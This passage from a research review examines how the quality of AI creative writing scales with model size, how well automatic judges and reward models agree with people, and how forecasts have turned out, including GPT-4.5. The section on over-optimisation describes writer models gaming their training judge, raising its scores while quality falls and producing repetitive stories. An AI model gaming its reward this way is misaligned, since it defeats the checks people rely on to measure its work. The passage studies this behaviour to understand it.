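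| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 150 million | 400 million | 980 million |
| Hours of training speech | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Listeners' score, male voice | 61.5 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Listeners' score, female voice | 68.1 | 72.0 | 72.3 |

In the expert's ratings, the small model averaged below 1.75 in all seven categories, and below 1.25 for emotions, foreign words and sounds such as "shh". The medium model averaged at least 1.75 in every category. The gains from medium to large were smaller, and the large model still averaged only about 2 for emotions. Łajszczak and colleagues concluded that emergent abilities begin at around the medium size.

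Their results fit a gradual curve equally well, since a curve that rises quickly and then levels off would also produce a large first gain and a small second one. To show a jump, the team would have needed even smaller models whose scores stayed flat until the medium size. The expert's scale could also hide early progress, because every reading with no audible emotion scores a 1, however close it comes to conveying some. Parameters and data grew together, so it's impossible to tell from the experiment which of them produced the improvement.

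*A Confederacy of Models* (Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams, 2023) is the best-known evidence of a jump in humour. They asked 12 chatbots and five creative-writing students to describe a fight between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of John Kennedy Toole's comic novel *A Confederacy of Dunces*. Other writing students rated the stories. Here are the six writers with the highest overall scores.

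| Writer | Humour, out of 10 | Overall, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 6.0 | 80.2 |
| Claude 1.2 | 6.5 | 74.4 |
| Human students | 6.4 | 70.1 |
| Bing Chat | 6.2 | 69.5 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 3.3 | 63.0 |
| Koala, 13 billion parameters | 3.4 | 60.0 |

Overall scores decline fairly steadily across the chatbots, but humour drops by almost half between Bing Chat and GPT-3.5. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams suggested that humour might be an emergent ability. The gap between the funnier and less funny groups is probably real, although each chatbot wrote only five stories and received ten humour ratings. However, the gap is weak evidence about scale, because the chatbots came from different companies and the sizes of most of the leading ones were undisclosed. Bing Chat reportedly ran on GPT-4, so the funnier group may contain only two separate models.

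Later work on humour gives less reason to expect a jump. *HumorRank* (2026) used automatic judges to compare jokes by nine models and found that quality depended on comic technique, such as brevity and escalation, and not on scale alone. Some small models with specialised fine-tuning matched much larger ones. In *Diminishing Returns of Intelligence* (2026), people talked to a robot for two minutes, and the size of the model behind it made no substantial difference to how funny or coherent they found it. Two minutes may be too short for a larger model's advantages to show.

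There is much more data on verse, but it doesn't include human ratings. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, collected 1.1 million poems from 16 open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used a pronouncing dictionary to count how many different words each model rhymed with another word within two lines. The totals ranged from 3,794 for a 4-billion-parameter model to 6,929 for a 32-billion-parameter one, and their correlation with model size was 0.77. Larger models also had larger vocabularies, and the share of a model's vocabulary that it rhymed had a weaker link with size that wasn't statistically significant.

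All of these models could rhyme thousands of words, so if the ability to rhyme appears suddenly, it now does so below 3 billion parameters. Above that size, the correlation suggests that the ability grows with model size, but it can't distinguish a smooth rise from a series of steps. Matthews and Hamilton didn't measure metre or check whether the poems followed the requested form, so their study can't show whether the ability to write a correct sonnet, or a good one, appears suddenly.

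There seems to be no direct evidence for long narratives, where a model has the most chances to make an error. No published study appears to have had people rate long stories written by several sizes of the same model. The nearest is *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025), which had models rate the coherence of stories, some of which contained contradictions. Only large models' ratings separated the two kinds of story better than chance, and the best model put them just 1.66 points apart on a seven-point scale. Because this tested judging rather than writing, a model that overlooked a contradiction in someone else's story might still avoid one in its own.

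## Can automatic judges replace human raters?

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, paid professional writers $100 to rank ten sets of three short passages by quality. Ranking three passages gives three pairwise comparisons, so each comparison cost about $3.30. At that rate, measuring one win rate with a standard error of two percentage points takes about 625 comparisons, or $2,100, and long stories would cost far more. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, needed ratings for more than 750 saved versions of story-writing models. At 100 comparisons per version, professional writers would have cost about $250,000, which is probably why the team used an AI model as the rater.

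### How a judge reaches a verdict

The simplest automatic judge is an ordinary chatbot with instructions. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) tried several sets of instructions, including one for comparing two stories on qualities such as imagery and tension, and another for predicting which story would get more upvotes on Reddit. Chatbots can favour a story because of its position in the prompt, so they ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

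A reward model is a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single score for a whole response instead of probabilities for the next token. Researchers train it on pairs of responses in which people preferred one, using the Bradley–Terry model with one point of score equal to 174 Elo points. If story A scores two points more than story B, the reward model gives A an 88% chance of winning. Its loss on that pair is −ln 0.88, or 0.13, if people preferred A, and 2.13 if they preferred B. A judge that often gives the wrong story a high chance of winning can therefore do worse than one that gives every story a 50% chance, which has a loss of 0.69.

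A generative reward model also learns from preferences, but it writes its verdict as text, sometimes after a passage of reasoning.

### Does judging improve with scale?

Anthropic fitted an early scaling law for judges while developing its 2022 assistant. For reward models trained on comparisons of how helpful two replies were, Bai and colleagues found that

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 ln(P/10^11) + 0.015 ln(D/80,000)

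Accuracy is the share of new comparisons in which the model gives a higher score to the reply the crowd worker chose. It rises by 1.6 percentage points with ten times as many parameters, and by 3.5 points with ten times as many training comparisons. Raising accuracy from 72% to 80% through data alone would take about 200 times as many comparisons.

The formula didn't hold for comparisons of summaries. The reward models' behaviour on these changed sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and Bai and colleagues couldn't describe the results with a simple trend. They suspected a connection with the size of the model that had written the summaries (6 billion parameters).

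Accuracy also depends on how consistent the raters are. The largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did, even though it was trained on the workers' judgments. Individual workers' mistakes probably partly cancelled out during training. A judge can therefore predict raters' average opinion better than any one rater can.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, ran a much larger experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, treating the answer with more net votes as the better one. They measured loss on three kinds of test. Adversarial tests contain well-written answers with a planted flaw, such as a factual error. Objective tests use questions with right answers, mostly in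 maths, code and science. Subjective tests use the preferences of Chatbot Arena voters, trained annotators or GPT-4. The table shows how loss changed with more training data.

| Test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| Objective | Didn't improve on any test | Fell slightly on two tests, rose on some harder ones | Fell on all six |
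| Subjective | No downward trend | No downward trend | No downward trend |

The team calls the objective results emergent, but three model sizes are too few to distinguish a jump from a gradual improvement. On the subjective tests, the smallest model's results differed clearly from those of the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter models, which performed about equally well.

### Is style to blame?

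Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger judges improved in a way that lowered their scores on the subjective tests. StackExchange voters, like Arena voters, tend to favour long answers, and early in training the reward models relied on length even more than the voters did. They agreed with voters on 82% of pairs where voters had chosen the longer answer, but on only 57% where voters had chosen the shorter one. With more training, the first figure held steady and the second rose. The judges were learning to rely less on length, which would lower their agreement with raters who favour long answers.

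To test this explanation, the team applied a style correction like Arena's to the judges' scores. The correction had a large effect on the Arena and GPT-4 tests, which grew with model size and training. Style had been hiding some of the benefit of a larger judge, since the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one after the correction, except on GPT-4's preferences.

Style can't explain why more training data didn't help. Loss still showed no downward trend with data after correcting for style, and the team leaves the reason as an open question. The strongest evidence against the style explanation comes from the test on trained annotators' preferences, which also showed no trend and where the correction hardly changed the results. Overconfidence is also an unlikely cause, since the fitting procedure rescaled each judge's scores.

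The type of training data may matter more. After further training on 7,000 preference pairs collected for chatbots, the team's 72-billion-parameter model agreed with 66.7% of Arena votes after the style correction. With a different set of 800,000 pairs, the model agreed with 68.9%. The judges therefore hadn't reached the limit set by voters' disagreements, and suitable data could still improve them. Larger models also did better. Without the StackExchange training, models trained on the 800,000 pairs agreed with 66.2% of votes at 7 billion parameters and 68.1% at 72 billion. That gain of about two points for ten times the parameters is close to the 2022 formula's prediction.

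A smooth scaling law for a judge's loss doesn't show that the judge can replace human raters. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that validation loss for its POLAR reward models falls as a power law with model size and compute (R² = 0.99). But the WorldPM results show that a judge can keep improving at its training task while its agreement with people's tastes stays the same. None of WorldPM's subjective tests is about fiction, so they are only indirect evidence about judging stories.

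### Judging stories

Fein and colleagues built LitBench from a Reddit forum where people write stories from prompts. Its test set has 2,480 pairs of stories, and in each pair the story with more upvotes counts as the better one. Stories can collect more upvotes the longer they are online, so the team used only pairs in which the winner was posted later. They also removed pairs until longer stories won no more often than shorter ones. They trained their own judges on another 43,827 pairs.

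The best prompted chatbot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the more popular story 73% of the time, and the best trained judges managed 78%. The effect of size depended on the type of judge:

- Prompted chatbots improved with size. GPT-4.1 scored 70% and GPT-4.1 mini 63%, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 58%.
- Ordinary reward models depended heavily on which model family they were built from, especially at small sizes.
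- Generative reward models that gave only a verdict hardly improved with size, so one with 1 or 1.5 billion parameters was about as good as a larger one.
- Generative reward models that reasoned first started low and rose steadily with size, but only to 74%.

Careful selection of the training pairs mattered more than their number. A 1-billion-parameter reward model levelled off at 65% to 70% when trained on much larger but less carefully filtered sets, one with over a million pairs.

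These stories were all written by people, but a forecaster needs to compare stories written by models. Fein and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used their best reward model to pick the best and worst for each prompt. Crowd workers preferred the story it ranked best 57% of the time and the one it ranked worst 41% of the time. That margin is small for the two extremes of 64 stories, given that WebGPT's best-of-64 answers beat ordinary ones 68% of the time. Ordinary readers often disagree about fiction, so even a perfect judge might not have scored much higher. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these stories, although it scored 73% on the human-written ones.

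*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test, WritingPreferenceBench. Twenty models wrote responses in eight genres, in English and Chinese. The team discarded responses with obvious errors and had trained annotators score the rest from 0 to 3 for qualities such as originality and style. It kept 1,800 pairs in which at least two of three annotators agreed on which response was better. Reward models that output only a score picked the better response 52.7% of the time on average, and prompted chatbots did so 53.9% of the time.

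The paper contrasts these figures with 81.8% for generative reward models that reason before giving a verdict, but that is one model's score in English. The three such models average about 65% across both languages. The averages for the other types also combine very different scores, as the table shows.

| Kind of judge | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted chatbot | 58–73% | 42–69% |
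| Reward model that outputs a score | Up to 78% | 47–63% |
| Generative reward model that reasons first | Up to 74% | 50–82% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that larger judges aren't consistently better, partly because a 27-billion-parameter reward model did no better than an 8-billion one. The English half of that comparison is doubtful because the larger model's published scores match those of an unrelated 7-billion model in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. In Chinese, the 27-billion model scored 51% and the 8-billion one 52%, so the conclusion may still be right for that type of judge. Among the generative reward models, a 14-billion model scored higher than a 7-billion one from the same series, with 63% against 57% in English and 63% against 50% in Chinese, but a 7-billion model from another series beat both.

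The two benchmarks seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps a judge, and Raychev and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Their 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the reference labels 60% of the time before training. Training it to imitate a larger model's reasoning raised this to 65%, while reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts raised it to 83%. Fein and colleagues used imitation, so they may have trained their judges to reason in the wrong way.

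### When a model trains on its judge's verdicts

A judge's scores become less reliable once a model has been trained to increase them, because the model learns to write things that the judge scores too highly. Researchers call this over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises earlier experiments by Gao and others, in which quality at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the one it started from, and then fell.

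Aouad and colleagues add the number of comparisons used to train the judge, M. They find that the best achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K)

A judge trained on few comparisons can identify only moderately good responses, so pushing K far beyond ln M gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. Increasing M, the number of comparisons, from a thousand to a million doubles ln M but raises the limit on improvement by only 41%. The law fitted the experiments closely (R² of 97% to 99%), but they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to define quality, just as Gao's had used a fixed model.

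When Bai and colleagues checked their reward model against crowd workers' votes, it had predicted larger Elo gains during the assistant's training than the votes showed. Much of the gap arose because the workers' conversations differed from the prompts used to calculate the predictions, so over-optimisation was only part of the cause. In another experiment, they trained two reward models on separate halves of their data and used one to train the assistant. The two models' scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples, then began to diverge.

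Raychev and colleagues have made the most detailed study of this problem in fiction. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter judge, called Gold, on LitBench's Reddit votes. Gold labelled about 21,800 more pairs of human-written stories, which the team used to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these judges gave only a verdict, and others reasoned first. The team then used each small judge to train a writer model of up to 8 billion parameters. The writer produced two stories for a prompt, the judge picked one, and the training made the writer more likely to produce stories like it. Gold rated the writer's progress.

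On a fixed set of human stories, reasoning judges were more accurate than verdict-only judges at every size. Yet the writers they trained reached a lower peak rating in seven of eight matched settings, and the average difference over all eight was 126 Elo points. Among saved versions of a single reasoning judge, one that was 79.2% accurate trained a better writer than a later one that was 82.3% accurate. The reasoning and verdict-only judges also differed in their training, so reasoning itself may not explain the lower ratings.

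In one run, a writer's Gold rating fell from 803 to 501 during the last 140 training steps, while its rating from the judge used to train it rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The Gold ratings imply that the earlier version would win 85% of comparisons between the two, while the training judge's ratings imply that the later version would win 72%. A forecaster with only the training judge's ratings would have extrapolated a rising trend. The exact size of the fall in the Gold rating is uncertain, because the rating was 577 ten steps before the end.

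But Gold is a model too. It agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of new pairs of human stories, but how well it agrees with people about stories by writers trained on a judge's verdicts is unknown. All the models also came from one family, Qwen3, and Gold gave only a verdict, like the judges that came out ahead. When the team had another, larger Qwen3 model compare the best outputs in two settings, it showed no clear preference, picking the writers trained by verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 comparisons.

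Gold's ratings may also be unreliable because it compared stories two at a time and so could miss repetition across many stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories by the verdict-only judge's writer began with the same line when that writer's Gold rating was highest. Anyone who read several of them would notice. The experiment therefore shows that a more accurate judge can produce a writer that another judge rates lower, but not that people would have liked that writer's stories less.

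### Do judges favour AI writing?

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, asked people and an AI judge to rate the same 200 stories on eleven qualities, without telling them who or what had written each story. Half were human stories from Reddit, and five language models wrote the rest. Here are the average scores out of 5 for four of the qualities.

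| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | AI judge: human stories | AI judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |

People found little difference between the AI and human stories, while the judge scored the AI stories significantly higher on every quality. It gave every AI story full marks for creativity, so its creativity scores couldn't distinguish one model from another or reveal a trend. Even among the human stories, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and people's was highest for level of detail, at only 0.31, and was 0.01 for surprise.

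Prompted judges can differ widely in how often they agree with experts. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu tested judges on pairs in which experts had preferred a human passage to an AI one. GPT-4o agreed with the experts in only 7.5% of pairs, while o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, agreed in 67.7%. The team's own small judge, trained on professional editors' corrections to AI writing, agreed in 99.8%. But a judge could score well on these pairs just by detecting AI text, since the AI detector Pangram scored 100%. When both passages were by people, the trained judge agreed with experts 67% of the time and Pangram did no better than chance.

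The bias may be towards a style that many models share rather than towards a judge's own writing. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how often judges chose feedback from smaller models in their own family with how often other judges chose the same feedback. The difference was +3.8 percentage points for Gemma, +2.6 for Llama and −2.8 for Qwen. Using a judge from another company may therefore not remove much of the bias.

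Telling the judge who wrote a text creates the opposite problem. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, tested 14 models as both judges and writers of literary passages. The judges favoured passages labelled as human-written by 25.8 percentage points, whichever model had written them.

A judge that favours AI writing may be right about what readers like. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), readers picked the AI story as more enjoyable in 67% of their choices. But experts often disagree with lay readers, as they did about the prompted imitations of famous authors and as *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) notes. The same judge could therefore be a reasonable substitute for a general audience but a terrible one for literary critics.

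### Reading a trend from a judge

If a judge favours all AI writing equally, the bias cancels out when it compares a small model with a large one, but not when it compares AI stories with human ones. Suppose a judge gives AI stories an undeserved 150 Elo points, and ratings rise by 55 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, as in several of the older experiments with human raters. The judge would then rate models as equal to human writers when they still needed about 500 times as many parameters to match them.

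If larger models write more in the style that a judge likes, the slope of the trend will be wrong too. Random errors do less harm because they usually only flatten a trend. Large differences are also easier to judge. Individual professional writers agreed with Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu's trained judge only 55% of the time when it scored two passages within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, but 80% when the gap was more than three points.

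Automatic judges may get the direction of a trend right but its steepness wrong. In Raychev and colleagues' fit for verdict-only judges, doubling a writer's parameters added 176 points to its Gold rating. That comes to 585 points for a tenfold increase, or a 97% win rate, which is about ten times the usual Elo gain from human raters. Larger writers may partly account for this by having learned more from their judges. But a single judge also applies the same preferences to every pair, without the disagreements that keep human win rates closer to 50%, so a slight but consistent advantage can look very large.

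A trend in an automatic judge's verdicts is therefore best treated as a forecast of that judge's future verdicts. It is more likely to hold for readers if none of the models trained on verdicts from that judge or a similar one, and if people have checked some of the comparisons. A forecaster with a limited budget could use the judge for every model size and pay people to compare only the smallest model with a middle one, and the middle one with the largest. At the professional writers' rates, 625 comparisons of each pair would cost about $4,200. If the people's win rates rose much less than the judge's between the middle and largest models, the forecaster would know not to extend the judge's trend to larger models.

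## How are such forecasts made, and how have they turned out?

Forecasters start with ratings from people, or from an automatic judge that people have checked. They then make a prediction in one of three main ways: extrapolating from small models of one family, pooling public models from many families, or projecting a trend over time. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on tasks with right answers. The record for creative work consists of a few launches, an informal poll, a bet and some surveys.

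### Small models of one family

The first method works like the scaling law for loss, with ratings in place of loss:

1. Train models of several sizes on the same mix of data and give them the same post-training.
2. Have every model write from the same prompts, and have one group of raters compare the results.
3. Fit Elo ratings, with a fixed set of human stories as the anchor.
4. Fit a line through the ratings against the logarithm of training compute, leaving out the largest model.
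5. Check the line against the largest model, then refit it with all the models and extend it to the planned one.
6. Convert the predicted rating into a win rate.

Forecasting by extending a line through earlier models' ratings assumes that the next model will be built the same way, that the raters won't change, and that the line will stay straight. The line bent for Anthropic's assistants between 13 and 52 billion parameters.

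A model family also rarely has enough sizes for a precise forecast. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, note that most open families have only three to five. If a family has four sizes, evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale, and their ratings typically lie about 15 Elo points from the true line, the 95% interval for the next size up is about 102 points either way. When the fitted line puts the next model 55 points above the current one, the predicted win rate runs from 43% to 71%, so the larger model might not be better. With eight sizes, the interval shrinks to about 47 points either way, or a win rate of 51% to 64%.

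### Many families at once

Ruan and his co-authors make forecasts from models that other people have already released, without training any themselves. They call this method an observational scaling law. It is difficult because the same amount of compute produces much more ability in some model families than in others, so a single curve of ability against compute would fit badly.

They began with the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense, maths and programming. Then they applied principal component analysis, which finds weighted averages of the scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first average, PC-1, explained nearly 80% of the variation. It draws on all eight benchmarks, with the most weight on GSM8K and the least on a test of truthfulness. They interpreted it as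 general capability. The second average emphasised reasoning and the third programming. Together, the three explained about 97% of the variation.

For each family, they relate a capability S to training compute C:

S = θ log C + ν

Here θ is how quickly the family turns compute into capability, and ν is its starting level. They then relate the capabilities to the error rate E on whatever task they want to predict:

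ln(E / (1 − E)) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

The constants θ and ν differ between families, but all families share the same β's and α. Within each family, PC-1 rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9). The slopes ranged from 0.13 per tenfold increase in compute for Meta's older OPT models to 0.58 for CodeLlama, a family trained specially on code. Llama 2 had a slope of 0.52. On the fitted lines, OPT would need thousands of times as much compute to match a Llama 2 model trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

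The second formula uses a model's benchmark scores and doesn't need its compute, so it can include commercial models whose makers reveal nothing about training. Ruan and colleagues report that it predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, using tools over many steps, from models weaker than GPT-3.5. It also predicted several supposedly emergent abilities from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They found that 10 to 20 well-chosen models were enough to reproduce their main results.

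The formula would suit preference data well. If E is the share of comparisons that a model loses to a fixed set of human stories, the left-hand side is the Elo gap multiplied by a constant. A forecaster would therefore fit a straight line from capability to Elo, as the Bradley–Terry model requires.

The benchmarks are doubtful predictors of how much people will like a story, since all eight have answers that someone can mark. Ruan and colleagues also used base models in their main analysis to avoid the complications of instruction tuning, although they found similar results for tuned models. An observational law could account for a model like DeepSeek's R1, whose extra training improved its maths but not its stories, by giving reasoning no weight when predicting story quality. But it would make the same prediction for two models with the same benchmark scores even if their prose differed,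 and post-training can easily produce such a pair.

### Projecting a trend over time

A third method uses a model's release date. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted benchmark scores in two steps. First they fitted a straight line from release date to Chatbot Arena Elo, using only models that were the best yet when released. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve from Elo to benchmark score, using all their models. To predict a score for January 2026, they read the expected Elo for that date off the line, then the expected score for that Elo off the curve.

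They compared this with five alternatives, which started from compute instead of date, used PC-1 instead of Elo as the middle step, or skipped that step. To backtest the methods, they sorted 38 models by release date into four roughly equal groups. Starting with the first group, they fitted each method to all the groups so far and predicted the next one. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points for leading models across six benchmarks.

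| Starting point | Straight to the benchmark | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better predictor than compute in both two-step versions. A later date reflects better algorithms and data as well as more compute. For creative work, it would also reflect better post-training, which a curve based on compute leaves out. Pimpale and colleagues used the Elo version for their forecasts because nearly every leading model had an Arena rating, although PC-1 had a slightly smaller error.

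The method assumes the whole industry will keep improving at the same pace, for whatever reasons. If companies run short of chips or find a new way to train, the trend line can't account for it. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the backtest provides little evidence about forecasts a year ahead. Arena's ratings also have problems, such as selective testing and voters who reward style.

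Forecasting the quality of stories requires only the first half of the method, which predicts Elo, because an Elo rating already measures preference. The backtest measured how well Elo predicted benchmark scores and how well the full method performed, but not how far predicted Elo ratings were from the real ones. Future ratings are also hard to check because Elo has no fixed anchor, so Pimpale and colleagues advise reading their Elo forecasts relative to the models of early 2025.

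### What had happened by January 2026

The team made forecasts for three tests of AI agents. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, Cybench consists of hacking challenges, and RE-Bench consists of AI research problems on which human experts score 1. The "simple agent" forecasts are for models with a few basic tools, and the "best agent" forecasts are for the most carefully engineered systems.

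| Test | Simple agent, January 2026 | Best agent, January 2026 | Date for a high score by the best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | No forecast |

SWE-bench Verified is the easiest of these to check. By the end of 2025, Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extra computation while answering. The forecast for the best agent was about five points too high. That is a good result, since a forecast of no change would have missed by about 20 points. The best public score the team listed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when they wrote was 62.2%.

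The forecast for simple agents was much less accurate. Opus 4.5 scored about 74%, some 20 points above the forecast, on the benchmark's own leaderboard for a minimal agent that can do little except type commands. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too conservative, since they fitted the curve mostly to models that didn't reason at length before answering. They had forecast a gap of 33 points between simple and elaborate agents, but the gap had mostly closed, apparently because newer models need less engineering around them.

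Comparing the two errors shows that the trend in the best available result held up well, even though companies changed how they achieved it, while the trend for one fixed way of using the models didn't. A forecast of the best story anyone can get from a model may likewise be more reliable than a forecast of the story it writes from a one-line prompt, though nobody has tested this.

### GPT-4.5 as a test of scale

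OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model so far, in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder who had already left the company, wrote that it had used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an “odd” model, question its price* reprints his post. Karpathy had looked forward to the release for two years because it would show how much improvement comes from training a bigger model. He expected it to advance on tasks that depend on knowledge, creativity, analogies and humour, but not much in maths or code, because it wasn't a reasoning model.

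GPT-4.5 is the nearest thing in recent years to a public experiment on scale and creative work, but it doesn't isolate the effect of scale. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), the company also changed the architecture and optimisation, and used new post-training techniques with data from smaller models.

OpenAI's testers compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o on three kinds of request. DeepBenchmark's *GPT-4.5* matches each published win rate to its category.

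| Kind of request | GPT-4.5's win rate over GPT-4o | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| Creative | 56.8% | 48 |
| Everyday | 57.0% | 49 |
| Professional | 63.2% | 94 |

Nathan Labenz, a podcaster who writes about AI, also linked the 63% win rate to professional requests, in a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On GPT-4.5*. GPT-4.5's lead was therefore smallest for creative work, though only trivially smaller than for everyday requests. Labenz recalled that GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 about 70% of the time, a gap of 147 Elo points.

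GPT-4.5 improved more visibly on questions with right or wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, it answered 62.5% of questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 71.4%, compared with 53.6% for GPT-4o. Accuracy and win rates aren't on the same scale, but the pattern resembles Google's Parti results, in which a larger model improved more at matching the prompt than in realism.

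The testers apparently could not call a tie, and Mowshowitz wanted to see the results with that option. Ties matter when two models are this close. If 40% of the pairs were so alike that testers effectively chose at random, then an overall win rate of 56.8% means GPT-4.5 won about 61% of the pairs where testers could see a difference.

In most of the older experiments, a tenfold increase in parameters added 50 to 60 Elo points. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* reports rumours that GPT-4o uses as few as 60 billion parameters for each token, and estimates about 600 billion for GPT-4.5. If both numbers are right, the step was tenfold, and the predicted win rate is 57% to 58.5%. The actual results were close to this for creative requests (56.8%) and everyday requests (57.0%), but not for professional ones. The two close matches are encouraging, but the prediction was calculated after the fact from unconfirmed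 sizes, and the two models had different post-training.

Labenz came closer to a real forecast. He calculated that adding almost 100 points to GPT-4o's Arena rating would, in theory, put GPT-4.5 in first place by about 75 points. GPT-4.5 did reach first place, including in creative writing, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena*. But a new version of xAI's Grok-3 arrived at the same time and tied with it overall, so the lead was far smaller than 75 points. Part of the error came from using the highest of the three win rates. With the creative win rate, the same calculation gives a lead of about 30 points.

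### Karpathy's poll

Karpathy also ran his own test. He gave both models five amusing prompts and posted the pairs of answers on X without naming the models, and his followers voted for the better answer in each pair. *GPT-4.5* (2025), an article on Investing.com, lists the results.

| Prompt | Votes for GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 mocks GPT-4, and GPT-4 answers back | 56% |
| A stand-up routine about OpenAI | 43% |
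| A new literary genre that mixes cyberpunk, magic and ancient myth | 35% |
| A nostalgic poem by a retired search engine | 35% |
| The to-do list of a black hole with impostor syndrome | 36% |

The older model won four of the five comparisons. GPT-4.5's average share was 41%, which puts it about 63 Elo points behind, whereas OpenAI's testers had put it 48 points ahead on creative requests. Karpathy was surprised, because he thought GPT-4.5's answers were better in tone, rhythm and creativity.

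It isn't entirely clear which model GPT-4.5 lost to. Karpathy's post refers to GPT-4, while *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) names GPT-4o. If it was the original GPT-4, the result is even harder to reconcile with OpenAI's, since GPT-4o was stronger on Arena.

The small number of prompts helps explain the result. Voters all judged the same five pairs of answers, one pair per prompt, so adding more voters would not make up for a weak answer from the better model. Suppose GPT-4.5 wins 57% of such comparisons. If all the voters agreed about each pair, it would still lose at least four out of five about 11% of the time. If they agreed only slightly, as general readers of imitated prose did, a large vote would favour the better model more reliably, and the probability would fall to about 4%. Bad luck is therefore a possible explanation, but a weak one.

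The choice of prompts may have made luck more important. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *On GPT-4.5* thought the paired answers' most obvious feature was their similarity, and that both were bad in much the same way, with unfunny jokes and clumsy verse. All five prompts were for short comic or whimsical pieces, which give a larger model little chance to use its wider knowledge or keep a plot straight. Arena's creative-writing voters supply thousands of their own prompts, so GPT-4.5's first place there is better evidence of how it compares on the average request.

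Others blamed the voters. The forecaster Peter Wildeford said that ranking models by their writing requires people who can recognise good writing, and that many can't. The writer Nabeel Qureshi thought the difference between the two poems was stark and the public had got it wrong. They may be right, since experts and general readers reached opposite verdicts on prompted imitations of famous authors, and people who vote while scrolling may reward whatever is easiest to take in.

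Mowshowitz's own judgments don't fit this theory well. He thinks highly of GPT-4.5's taste, but when he judged the pairs himself, he agreed with the public on all but one and preferred the older model's answer in three of the five. He said that in those three, both answers were bad and one was slightly less awful. He also warned that "taste" can become circular if the only sign of having it is preferring what other people with taste prefer. Independent experts could avoid this problem by judging the same pairs without knowing which model wrote each answer. The voters' taste would be a good explanation if the experts agreed with one another and disagreed with the public, but if they disagreed among themselves, the answers in each pair probably didn't differ much in quality.

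Karpathy later gave up on this sort of test. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he worried about small samples and confirmation bias, and said he no longer really knew how good the models were. The poll is therefore weak evidence of how quickly quality improves with compute, but better evidence that ten times the compute didn't produce an improvement that casual readers could see in every short joke.

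### A bet about pictures

The clearest public success was a bet about image generators. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that they would soon combine several details correctly. The best generators of the time could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but when asked to put the lipstick on the fox, they tended to put it on the astronaut.

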